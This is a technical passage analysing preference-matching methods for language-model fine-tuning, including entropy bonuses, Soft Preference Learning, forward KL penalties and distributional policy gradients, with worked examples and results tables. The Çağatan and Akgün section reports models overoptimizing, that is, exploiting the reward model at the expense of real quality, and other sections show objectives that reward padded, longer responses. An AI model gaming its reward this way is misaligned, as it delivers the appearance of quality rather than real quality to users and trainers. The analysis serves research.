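| 0.5 | α = 0.5 | 1.57 | 221 | 5.13 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | KL-regularized | 1.98 | 115 | 4.91 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 1 | α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 1 | α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1 | KL-regularized | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 0.01 |

The main result for Llama is a drop in divergence from 2.23 to 1.57, or about 30%, at β = 1. For OPT, it is a drop from 1.16 to 0.68, or 41%, at β = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Conditional preference matching had the lower divergence in all 18 comparisons across the two models.

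The size of the improvement is less clear, because each headline figure is the largest gain for that model. Llama's best improvement was 13% at β = 0.1 and 26% at β = 0.5. OPT's was 19% at β = 0.5 and 24% at β = 1, where the divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89. The β = 1 baseline is also a weak comparison. Its KL from the reference model is 0.01 for Llama and 0.00 for OPT, so training had barely changed it, and the 2.23 roughly measures the untrained reference model.

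How much perplexity increases depends on the threshold α. For OPT at β = 1, perplexity was 6.64 with KL-regularized training, 6.78 at α = 0.5, 7.94 at α = 0.3 and 20.82 at α = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5. They didn't ask people to rate the responses, so the main evidence about quality is perplexity, which is a rough measure.

### Tokens, responses and length

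Measured entropy fell after training with an entropy bonus, although the bonus should make outputs more varied. For Llama at β = 1 and α = 0.3, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the model on responses above the threshold. The increase in length could also explain the drop, depending on whether the probabilities in the experiments are for tokens or whole responses.

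The paper defines everything for whole responses, but the numbers make sense only per token. An entropy of 1.05 per response would mean that Llama was sampling from about three texts per prompt, which is implausible for 108-token answers. At most three responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, and a 100-token response with a perplexity of 5.5 has a probability of around 10^−74. If the threshold applied to whole responses, almost none would reach it and every setting would behave like the KL-regularized baseline, but the results change a good deal with α.

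If the entropy is per token, multiplying it by the average response length gives a rough total for the whole response. This total is 1.05 × 108 = 113 for the KL-regularized Llama and 0.79 × 254 = 201 at α = 0.3, and it rose in all nine Llama settings. Because the objective sums the bonus over the response, a model can increase the bonus by writing longer responses, even if each token becomes more predictable.

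A threshold on tokens also changes the target. The best policy then gives a response a weight of

exp(r(y)) × the reference probabilities of its below-threshold tokens

Tokens above the threshold receive no penalty. Suppose at some position the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. KL-regularized training uses these probabilities as weights. They add up to 1, so adding a position doesn't increase the total weight of the possible continuations. With α = 0.3, the weights become 1, 1 and 0.05, which add up to 2.05. A hundred such positions multiply the total weight by about 10^31. In the original method, each position multiplies it by 50,272.

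So the conditional objective favors long responses, and does so more strongly at lower thresholds. The Llama table shows this pattern at every β. Every run at α = 0.1 averaged 256 tokens, which suggests that nearly all responses hit a length limit, an extreme form of the paraphrase problem.

The guarantee also becomes weaker, because two responses have the odds that the reward model implies only if their below-threshold tokens have the same combined reference probability, for instance if neither has any. At α = 0.3, at most three tokens can reach the threshold at any position, so ordinary prose will often include tokens below it.

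At β = 1 and α = 0.1, Llama had the lowest entropy in the table and the highest perplexity, although the paper defines both on the model's own outputs. A few very improbable outputs could produce this combination. It would be easier to explain if perplexity were measured on fixed test responses, because a high value would then mean that the model had moved away from ordinary text.

### How good is a divergence of 1.57?

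For comparison, a completely collapsed policy always gives the higher-reward response of any two. Its divergence on a pair is −ln p, where p is the reward model's preference probability for that response. Since p is at least one half, the divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.693. On a 70/30 pair it is 0.357.

Every Llama result in the table is above 0.693, and the best is 1.33. Of the 12 OPT results, only the headline 0.684 is below 0.693. By this measure, conditional preference matching improved on standard training but nearly always did worse than perfect preference collapse would have. A policy that always chose a response to which the reward model gives a 21% chance would score 1.57.

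Such high scores are possible because the probability of a whole text depends on much more than its quality. Xiao and colleagues found that when they compared two responses from the same reference model, one usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, and they suspect that differences in length are the reason. If each token lowers the log probability by about one, a 50-token response is e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) times as likely as a 100-token one. Matching a 70/30 preference would require the two log probabilities to differ by only 0.847.

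This raises a doubt about the improvement. When nearly all responses are around 254 tokens long, they differ less in length, and the policy's preferences between paired responses could become less extreme without the model learning anything about what people prefer. Comparing the methods on pairs of equal length would test this. Length isn't the whole explanation, though, because divergence doesn't fall steadily as length rises. At β = 1, Llama's longest responses came at α = 0.1, where divergence was worse than at α = 0.3.

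### Entropy without a reference model

Later work has tested entropy bonuses without a reference model to constrain the policy. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, and used GPT-4o mini to compare the results with reference summaries. They anticipated that a model could increase the entropy term just by writing longer responses, so they divided the term by response length.

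Dividing the entropy bonus by response length removes the incentive to ramble, but the policy no longer matches preferences. For responses of 100 tokens, the division reduces an entropy weight of 1 to 0.01, which raises the preference odds to the hundredth power, so a 70/30 preference becomes more than 10^36 to 1. The experiments therefore test whether entropy can keep training stable, and don't replicate the preference-matching results.

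The entropy bonus did not keep training stable. At a learning rate where KL-regularized training worked well, all three models quickly *overoptimized*, exploiting the reward model at the expense of real quality. A lower rate stabilized the 1B model, but that model did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8B model overoptimized with all six bonus sizes, even at lower learning rates, and never beat its starting point. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it stabilized the 1B model at the higher rate but not the 2.8B model.

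Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus gives more reward for text to which the policy assigns low probability, so it doesn't pull the policy back. They ran each setting only once and describe the link between entropy and overoptimization as a correlation. Still, their explanation applies directly to the original preference-matching objective, which has no reference term. The conditional version does pull the policy toward the reference model, but only for unlikely tokens.

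The same paper contains a derivation that bears on another problem. Xiao and colleagues list as future work a version of preference matching that trains directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, as direct preference optimization does. Çağatan and Akgün derive such a loss for maximum-entropy training in general. With the entropy weight set to 1, the loss for a comparison in which A beats B is

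−ln [π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))]

If 70% of annotators choose coffee over tea, the average loss is lowest when the policy is 7/3 times as likely to suggest coffee as tea, which is preference matching. However, the loss depends only on this ratio, so it is the same whether the policy gives the two drinks probabilities of 70% and 30% or seven and three in a billion, with the rest going to text that nobody compared.

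Çağatan and Akgün use the derivation to explain Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a popular method that needs no reference model. SimPO makes two additions to this loss that move it away from preference matching. It requires the preferred response to score higher by a margin, and a margin of 1 shifts the split between the drinks from 70/30 to 81/19. It also divides log probabilities by length, which sharpens the split much further for long responses. SimPO works well in practice, but its success isn't evidence that a model can match preferences without a reference model.

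Conditional preference matching uses the reference model to turn the full entropy bonus on or off at a threshold. Soft Preference Learning, by Slocum and colleagues, instead applies both the entropy bonus and the reference-model term everywhere and weights them separately.

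## Weighting entropy and the reference model separately

The KL penalty in standard RLHF combines two terms under one weight:

KL(policy || reference) = −H(policy) + H(policy, reference)

The first term is the policy's entropy with a minus sign, so a penalty on KL is partly a bonus for variety. The second is the *cross-entropy*, −Σ policy(y) ln reference(y), which is large when the policy often writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. A developer who lowers β to loosen the tie to the reference model therefore also shrinks the bonus for variety. Slocum and colleagues blame this coupling for the loss of diversity. In Soft Preference Learning the policy instead maximizes

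average reward + α H(policy) − β H(policy, reference)

Here α is the weight on entropy, not the probability threshold in conditional preference matching. Setting α = β gives the standard objective, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the original preference-matching objective.

### The optimum

The best policy is

policy(y) = reference(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z

If there are two responses and a share p of people prefer y, this is proportional to reference(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). With more responses, and preferences that follow the Plackett–Luce model, p is the share of people who would choose y first. In odds:

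policy odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (preference odds)^(1/α)

In the drinks example, setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives odds of 9^0.1 × 7/3 ≈ 2.91, or a split of about 74/26. Slocum and colleagues call the ratio α/β the *global temperature*.

| α | β | Global temperature | Coffee / tea (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 99.998 / 0.002 |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 99.994 / 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 99.5 / 0.5 |
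| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 93.5 / 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 74.4 / 25.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 72.5 / 27.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 70.5 / 29.5 |

Exact proportions need α = 1, which keeps the exponent on the preference odds at one, and a β close to zero, which brings the factor from the reference odds close to one. Other settings can reach 70/30 by luck. With β = 0.1, an α of 1.26 gives 70/30 here because the extra flattening cancels the reference model's bias toward coffee. If the reference model favored tea 90 to 10, the right α would be 0.74. A developer has to pick one α for all prompts, and only α = 1 with a negligible reference term works for all of them. The conference slides by Slocum and colleagues show an 80/20 population turning into an 80/20 policy, which is correct only if the reference model has negligible influence or is evenly split to begin with.

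But making β negligible brings back the problem of nonsense and length. In the earlier example, the reference model gives three tokens at a position probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Raised to the power 0.1, these become 0.95, 0.90 and 0.74, which add up to 2.59. A hundred such positions multiply the total weight of the possible continuations by about 10^41, compared with 10^31 for conditional preference matching at a threshold of 0.3. So a setting close to exact proportions gives long responses a huge advantage at the optimum.

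*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) replaces the entropy weight with a minimum level of quality and maximizes entropy subject to that minimum. If average reward is the measure of quality, a minimum of 0.593 gives a 70/30 split for the drinks, and 0.763 gives 90/10. The minimum may be easier to set than α, but the method isn't designed to match people's proportions.

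### Training on comparison pairs

Slocum and colleagues also derive a version that needs no separate reward model. Solving the optimum for the reward gives

r(y) = α ln policy(y) − β ln reference(y) + α ln Z

The difference between two rewards doesn't contain ln Z, so the loss for a comparison in which A beats B is

−ln σ(α ln [policy(A)/policy(B)] − β ln [reference(A)/reference(B)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With α = β this is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), so the method takes a change to one coefficient in existing DPO code.

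That change has a large effect at high global temperatures. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, and in DPO the two terms then cancel, so every comparison starts at 50/50. In Soft Preference Learning, (α − β) ln [reference(A)/reference(B)] remains. With 50 tokens in A and 100 in B, as in the earlier comparison, the log ratio is about 50. At α = 0.11 and β = 0.1, the remaining term is 0.5, so the starting prediction is 62/38. At α = 1.1 it is 50, so the model starts out predicting with near certainty that the shorter response wins. Training must remove nearly all of that gap before the implied preferences can resemble any person's.

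This loss, like the maximum-entropy loss that Çağatan and Akgün derived, doesn't control how much probability the model assigns to text that nobody compared. The reference term doesn't change this, because it also enters as a ratio.

### Whole responses and single tokens

Raising the sampling temperature is an easier way to get variety. At temperature t, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescales them to add up to one. Soft Preference Learning does something similar to whole responses, since its optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled. In the drinks example, raising DPO's odds of 43,050 to the power 0.1 gives 2.91, as before. The two kinds of temperature are the same for single-token answers.

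For longer answers, scaling each token separately gives different results from scaling whole responses. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) imagine a model that answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" 30% of the time each, and gives irrelevant answers the other 10%. The first two share their first token, so token-level scaling treats "tap" as a 60% option and "close" as a 30% option. Scaling whole responses keeps the three answers equally likely, but token-level scaling at a temperature of 2 gives "close door" 33% and each "tap" answer 24%, if the irrelevant answers also share a first token.

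Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove the general point. Under sequence-level scaling, a token's weight is the sum of the powered probabilities of all the responses that it can lead to. Under token-level scaling, it is the power of their sum. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact gap. If s is the exponent, the sequence-level odds between next tokens a and b are the token-level odds multiplied by

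exp[(1 − s)(Hₛ(a) − Hₛ(b))]

Hₛ is the Rényi entropy of the continuations after each token, a relative of ordinary entropy that also measures spread.

These results are about sharpening, where s is above one. In that case, sequence-level scaling gives less probability to tokens with many uncertain continuations than token-level scaling does. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then nearly always continues the same way. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "b" and then picks between two equally likely continuations. With an exponent of 2, answers that start with "b" get 21.3% of the probability under sequence-level scaling and 30.8% under token-level scaling.

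When α is above β, Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution, so s is below one and the sign in the formula flips. In the same example, an exponent of one half gives the "b" answers 47.7% under sequence-level scaling and 44.9% under token-level scaling. Flattening whole responses therefore favors openings with many possible continuations, which is worrying if some of those openings lead to nonsense.

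Slocum and colleagues emphasize that global temperature preserves the ranking of responses, so the majority's favorite always remains the most likely one. This ranking applies to individual texts, and many unlikely texts can still gain a large combined probability. Suppose the 10% of irrelevant answers in the "tap" example consists of 100 texts with 0.1% each. At a global temperature of 2, each is still less likely than any sensible answer, but their combined probability rises from 10% to 66%.

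In practice the trained models stay much more coherent than this suggests. A likely reason is that the optimum poorly predicts what training produces. The comparisons consist almost entirely of ordinary text, so nothing in the data raises the probability of gibberish, and the fine-tuned model keeps most of the reference model's behavior.

### Diversity and quality on chat prompts

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. They kept β at 0.1 and trained a separate model at each of these global temperatures: 1 (ordinary DPO), 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11. The baseline was the DPO model sampled at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also combined higher temperatures with three filters that remove unlikely tokens, including *min-p*, which drops any token less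 than a tenth as likely as the most likely one.

The models wrote 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. The researchers measured diversity by the distance between the responses' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) and by GPT-4o mini's ratings of logical disagreement and of variety in content. They measured quality by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, the score from a separately trained reward model, and cross-entropy with the reference model. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO with plain temperature scaling on all nine curves plotting a diversity measure against a quality measure, and beat every sampling method on six.

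Two-sentence stories about a doctor show the difference. With DPO, the doctor is repeatedly named Amelia. At a token-level temperature of 1.4, the names vary, but fragments of code and foreign words appear. At a global temperature of 2, the stories vary and remain readable. Quality eventually falls as the global temperature rises, although Slocum and colleagues report that the output was never mostly nonsense, even at their highest settings.

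A similar test on political opinions used 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass quiz. On the median question, opinions varied about as much at a global temperature of 2 as in DPO at a token-level temperature of 1.4, and the text sampled at the global temperature was more coherent. Both tests show that the method increases spread, which is necessary for proportional sampling after a collapse but far from enough. Neither test compares the model's answers with a known split in a population.

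### Repeated attempts at math problems

The math experiments used a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, again with β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 solutions for each of 200 problems from GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, and 200 from the harder MATH dataset. They called a GSM8K problem hard if Mistral-Instruct-7B needed more than 64 tries to solve it, and took MATH's top difficulty level as hard. The percentages of problems solved at least once in 128 tries were:

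| Problems | DPO | DPO, token temp. 1.1 | DPO, token temp. 1.2 | Global temp. 1.1 | Global temp. 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 86.1 |

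On hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning solved about 10 percentage points more than standard DPO and 4 more than DPO with temperature scaling. It needed 84 tries to match DPO's result with 128.

On a single try, DPO solved a hard GSM8K problem 1.43% of the time on average, and Soft Preference Learning 1.24%. If every hard problem had the same 1.43% chance, DPO would have solved 84% of them in 128 tries. It solved 49%, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of the problems. Soft Preference Learning gained by spreading slightly fewer successes over more of them. Repetition was partly to blame for DPO's lower result, since 30–40% of its final answers in 128 tries were duplicates.

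This is a bad trade on easier problems. Standard DPO did better in every comparison on medium problems, regardless of the number of tries, and its lead was largest with few tries. On easy GSM8K problems, it solved 34.2% on the first try, against 24.3% at a global temperature of 1.1.

The gains on hard problems are also fragile. Raising the global temperature from 1.1 to 1.2 moved results on hard GSM8K problems from well above DPO's to well below them. With min-p sampling, which requires no retraining, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning on hard MATH problems. Each dataset has only 200 problems across its difficulty groups, so a 4-point lead may be a difference of only a few problems.

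Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same loss mostly for the opposite purpose, making the policy sharper. They also started from a Mistral-7B model and trained with three random seeds. At a global temperature of 0.9, accuracy on GSM8K as a whole rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, though the variation between seeds was about as large as the gain. Sharper models also did better on GSM8K with repeated tries, once the researchers adjusted each model's sampling temperature. More entropy helped only on a coding benchmark, with more than 100 tries per problem. This fits the pattern in the table, since most GSM8K problems aren't hard in Slocum and colleagues' sense.

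All of these math results come from settings far from proportional sampling. At a global temperature of 1.1, the optimal model in the drinks example would still suggest tea only once in about 16,000 responses. Slocum and colleagues got their best results short of α = 1, perhaps because of label noise, as they suggest, or the length problem. Their experiments support using a little more entropy than DPO provides, but give no reason to expect good text from exactly proportional sampling.

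### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models' calibration on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They had the models answer with a letter and compared the letters' probabilities with how often the answers were correct. DPO made calibration worse than before preference training. As the global temperature was raised, calibration soon became better than before preference training, with similar accuracy. Settings slightly above 1 improved both calibration and accuracy over DPO.

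This is good evidence that a larger entropy weight reduces overconfidence. It doesn't show an advantage for scaling whole responses, because each answer is a single letter and ordinary temperature scaling can correct the overconfidence as well, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also measures agreement with the facts, whereas preference matching requires agreement with people's choices.

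### Forward KL with an entropy bonus

Another way to separate the two terms is to keep the entropy bonus and reverse the direction of the KL penalty. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, maximize

average reward + α H(policy) − β KL(reference || policy)

(They swap the letters; α is the entropy weight here, as above.) At the optimum, the following quantity is the same for every response:

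r(y) + β reference(y)/policy(y) − α ln policy(y)

The solution has no simple formula. The middle term grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response approaches zero, so the policy must give some probability to every response the reference model can produce. Where the reference probability is zero, the middle term disappears and the policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), which is the softmax of the reward at α = 1. A reverse KL penalty would forbid these responses, even with an entropy bonus. Deng and colleagues see the freedom to produce them as the main attraction, since a model could then find solutions that its starting point never would. However, the softmax also gives probability to unlikely texts that are nonsense. Language models almost never give a text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the two penalties differ only in degree.

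For the drinks, an entropy weight of 1 and a forward KL weight of 0.1 give a split of about 72/28. Using reverse KL instead, with the same weights, is Soft Preference Learning with α = 1.1, and it gives 72.5/27.5. The direction of the KL term therefore hardly matters when the split is close to exactly proportional. But when both weights are 0.1, tea gets 1.8% with forward KL and 0.5% with reverse KL.

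Without the entropy bonus, forward KL protects minorities only weakly. Tea gets 1.1% at a weight of 0.1 and 0.012% at 0.001, the weight that Deng and colleagues use. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version of this for groups of similar reasoning paths in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. Under any fixed KL penalty, nearly all the probability goes to one group if the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty's weight.

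Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their full method, RAPO, also flattens the reference model where rewards are low. A lighter version leaves that out and so tests the objective above. They compared both with GRPO, a common reward-maximizing method, using a reverse KL penalty. The test problems came from the AIME, a US high-school competition, and the scores are the percentages solved within 1,024 tries:

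| Model and test | Before training | GRPO, reverse KL | Forward KL + entropy | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 63.0 |
| 3B, AIME 2025 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 65.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 77.7 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 80.9 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 71.4 |

Forward KL with an entropy bonus had the best score in three of the four rows and the worst in the other. Each test has about 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points and only the largest differences mean much. If the GRPO baseline had no entropy bonus, as appears to be the case, the comparison can't show whether the bonus or the direction of the KL term was responsible for the differences. Deng and colleagues report that RAPO's advantage shrinks when the model gets few tries.

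However, reverse KL worked better than forward KL for math in the *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

Forward KL is an average over the reference model's responses, but Deng and colleagues estimate it from the policy's own samples. Once the policy has nearly stopped producing a response, the samples seldom include it, so the term that should raise its probability again rarely takes effect.

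## Training toward an explicit target with distributional policy gradients

With an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, a developer influences the target distribution only through the reward and a few weights. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), a framework in which the developer specifies the target first. The developer states what share of the outputs should have some feature, calculates a distribution with those shares, and trains a policy to approximate it. The training step uses the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019).

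### From required shares to a target

A constraint fixes the average, over all outputs, of a feature φᵢ(y), such as whether a text suggests coffee. Requiring an average of 1 is a *pointwise* constraint, which every response must satisfy. If the required average is 0.7, the constraint is *distributional*, and only the outputs as a whole can satisfy or violate it. A developer can combine the two, for instance by requiring every biography to be about a scientist and half of them to be about women.

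Many distributions satisfy a given set of constraints. To keep the text fluent, Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL(target || reference). The standard way to find it is to attach a multiplier λᵢ to each constraint and another, ν, to the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

ln [target(y) / reference(y)] + 1 − Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y) − ν = 0

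The solution is the reweighted reference model, reference(y) × exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y)) / Z. For any other distribution c that satisfies the constraints,

KL(c || reference) = KL(c || target) + KL(target || reference)

so c is always farther from the reference model, by exactly its own distance from the target.

Suppose the reference model answers "Coffee" 60% of the time, "A cup of coffee" 30% and "Tea" 10%, and the developer requires 70% of answers to be coffee. The target distribution is then 46.7%, 23.3% and 30%, which keeps the two-to-one ratio between the coffee wordings. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.154. A 35/35/30 split also meets the requirement, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.195. The difference, 0.041, equals the split's KL divergence from the target.

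A pointwise constraint would require an infinite λ, so if all the constraints are pointwise, Khalifa and colleagues use the filtered reference model instead. If only some are, large finite values of λ come close enough.

### Fitting the feature weights

When several features overlap, the λs have no simple formula. Khalifa and colleagues estimate them by *importance sampling*, which uses samples from one distribution to calculate averages under another. They draw texts from the reference model, weight each by exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y)), and calculate the weighted average of each feature. Gradient descent then adjusts the λs until these averages are close to the required ones. The same texts can be reused for every value of λ.

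If ten samples contain nine coffees and one tea, the weighted share of coffee is 9e^λ / (9e^λ + 1). Setting this to 0.7 gives the correct value, λ = −1.35. But if the ten happen to include two teas, λ comes out as −0.54, and the resulting target has 84% coffee instead of 70%. Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples, which makes this kind of error small unless a feature is very rare.

Their looser stopping rule ends the search when the squared errors add up to less than 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points for a single constraint. A search for a 50% share that starts much lower can therefore stop at about 40%, and training would then aim for 40%.

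### Deriving the gradient

DPG trains a policy to approximate the fitted target by minimizing forward KL. Only one part of this divergence depends on the policy, the cross-entropy −Σ target(y) ln policy(y). The direction that reduces it fastest is

Σ target(y) ∇ ln policy(y)

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. If samples from the target were available, this would be ordinary supervised training on them. Parshakova and colleagues multiply and divide by the policy's probability, which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

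average over policy samples of [target(y) / policy(y)] ∇ ln policy(y)

Responses get a weight above one if the policy produces them too rarely and below one if it produces them too often.

The target probability of y is P(y)/Z, where P(y) = reference(y) × exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y)) and Z is the sum of P(y) over all y. Importance sampling also estimates Z, because P(y)/policy(y) has expected value Z when y is sampled from the policy. Z stays the same throughout training, so estimates from successive batches can be averaged.

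The last component is a *baseline*, a constant subtracted from every weight to reduce noise. The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so ∇ ln policy(y) averages to zero over the policy's samples, and subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) uses the average weight as the baseline, which is Z for the unnormalized weights and 1 after division by Z.

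### One update for the drinks

Suppose the policy starts as the reference model, with 90% coffee and 10% tea, and the target is 70% coffee and 30% tea. Its only parameter is the log odds of coffee, which start at ln 9, or 2.20. With λ = −1.35, P is 0.233 for coffee and 0.1 for tea, so their sum, Z, is 0.333.

| | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| P / policy | 0.259 | 1 |
| Weight after dividing by Z | 0.778 | 3 |
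| Weight minus the baseline of 1 | −0.222 | 2 |
| Change in log probability per unit of log odds | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Contribution to the update | −0.022 | −1.8 |

A batch of nine coffees and one tea gives an average contribution of −0.2, which equals the target's 70% minus the policy's 90%. With a step size of 1, the log odds of coffee fall to 2.00 and the split becomes 88/12. Further updates move the split toward 70/30.

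### Why rare responses make training noisy

Nearly all of that update came from one tea. About 35% of ten-response batches from a 90/10 policy contain no tea. Without the baseline, every coffee in such a batch has a weight of 0.778, so the update makes coffee more likely. With the baseline, the weight is −0.222, and the update moves the policy slightly toward the target. The baseline also cuts the variance of a single contribution by 59%. Once the policy reaches 70/30, both weights equal 1, so subtracting the baseline makes every contribution zero, whereas without it chance differences between batches would keep moving the policy.

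The noise grows quickly as the minority response becomes rarer. The variance of the weights is

Σ target(y)² / policy(y) − 1

which is 0.44 for a 90/10 policy and about 89 for a 99.9/0.1 policy. In the second case tea has a weight of 300 and appears about twice in a batch of 2,048. At the KL-regularized optimum for β = 0.1, where tea appears once in 43,000 responses, its weight would be about 12,900, and 95% of such batches would contain no tea. DPG is therefore much better at preserving a minority response than at bringing one back, and it makes sense to start from the reference model and not from a policy that has already collapsed.

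Length makes this worse, because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios between the target's and the policy's probabilities at each token. If the target's probability is 5% higher at every token, a 40-token text has a weight of about 7, but a 1,000-token text has a weight of about 10^21. Real weights should be less extreme, because ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. The GDC experiments used texts of only 25 to 40 tokens.

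Larger batches reduce noise slowly, since halving it takes four times as many samples. Korbak and colleagues tested how much the baseline helps when training GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, to use the word "amazing". With the baseline and batches of 256, half of the outputs contained the word after 1 million samples. Batches of 2,048 needed 4 million samples to reach half. Without the baseline, training with batches of 256 never reached half. Go and colleagues found that large batches reduced the variance of DPG's weights, but DPG still did worse than training with other divergences.

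Off-policy sampling addresses a different source of instability. Parshakova and colleagues struggled to get DPG to converge when sampling from the changing policy. They instead sampled from a frozen copy, q, with weights of target(y)/q(y), and replaced the copy only when the current policy did better on held-out data. Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out data, so they replaced the copy when the policy's estimated forward KL from the target was lower than the copy's. Freezing the copy keeps the sampling distribution steady, and replacing it with a better one makes the weights less extreme. In tests on three words that GPT-2 used in roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 texts, training converged much faster with these replacements than with a permanently fixed copy, and the advantage was larger for rarer words.

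### The original experiments

Parshakova and colleagues tested DPG on strings of 30 binary digits that all contained a certain pattern. They trained an ordinary model on a small dataset, used features such as the pattern's presence to build a target, and then trained a policy toward it. With 500 training strings, the policy's cross-entropy on test data was 24% lower than the ordinary model's but 18% above the theoretical minimum. With 5,000 strings, it was within 6% of the minimum. In this toy setting they could also train on samples drawn directly from the target. DPG, which relies on reweighting instead, had a cross-entropy at most 2% higher than this direct method.

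Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to social bias. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies the model then generated were about women, based on the pronouns used. The researchers used word lists to identify the subjects' professions.

| Experiment | Feature | Before (%) | Requested (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 36.7 |
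| Four professions | Science | 1.5 | 40 | 20.1 |
| | Art | 10.0 | 40 | 31.6 |
| | Business | 10.9 | 10 | 10.2 |
| | Sports | 19.5 | 10 | 11.9 |
| Artists, half women | Art | 11.4 | 100 | 88.6 |
| | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 36.6 |
| Scientists, half women | Science | 1.2 | 100 | 74.7 |
| | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 28.8 |

Khalifa and colleagues also report the gender result as 35.6%. By either figure, the share of women rose about fivefold but stayed well below half. The loose stopping rule may explain much of this shortfall, since a 40% target would leave a gap of only 3 or 4 points. It can't explain the science result, where the policy missed by about 20 points. Science was the rarest feature and so had the largest weights, and the noise in training probably contributed to the miss.

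Another experiment suggests that noise isn't the only obstacle. Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of them. This is close to training on samples from the target, without importance weights. When the loss on held-out texts was lowest, only 56% of the model's outputs contained the word. Further training raised the percentage but made the model memorize its training texts. A small model may be unable to represent such a target well, or may need far more examples to learn it.

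Korbak and colleagues repeated the gender experiment and found that the policy's diversity barely fell. Distinct-1, which is lower when a text repeats its own words, went from 0.90 to 0.89. Self-BLEU-5, which is higher when different texts share phrases, stayed at 0.90. They took a small KL from the reference model as a sign that the text had stayed natural, and used no human ratings of fluency. The KL was 0.71 without the baseline and 0.66 with it.

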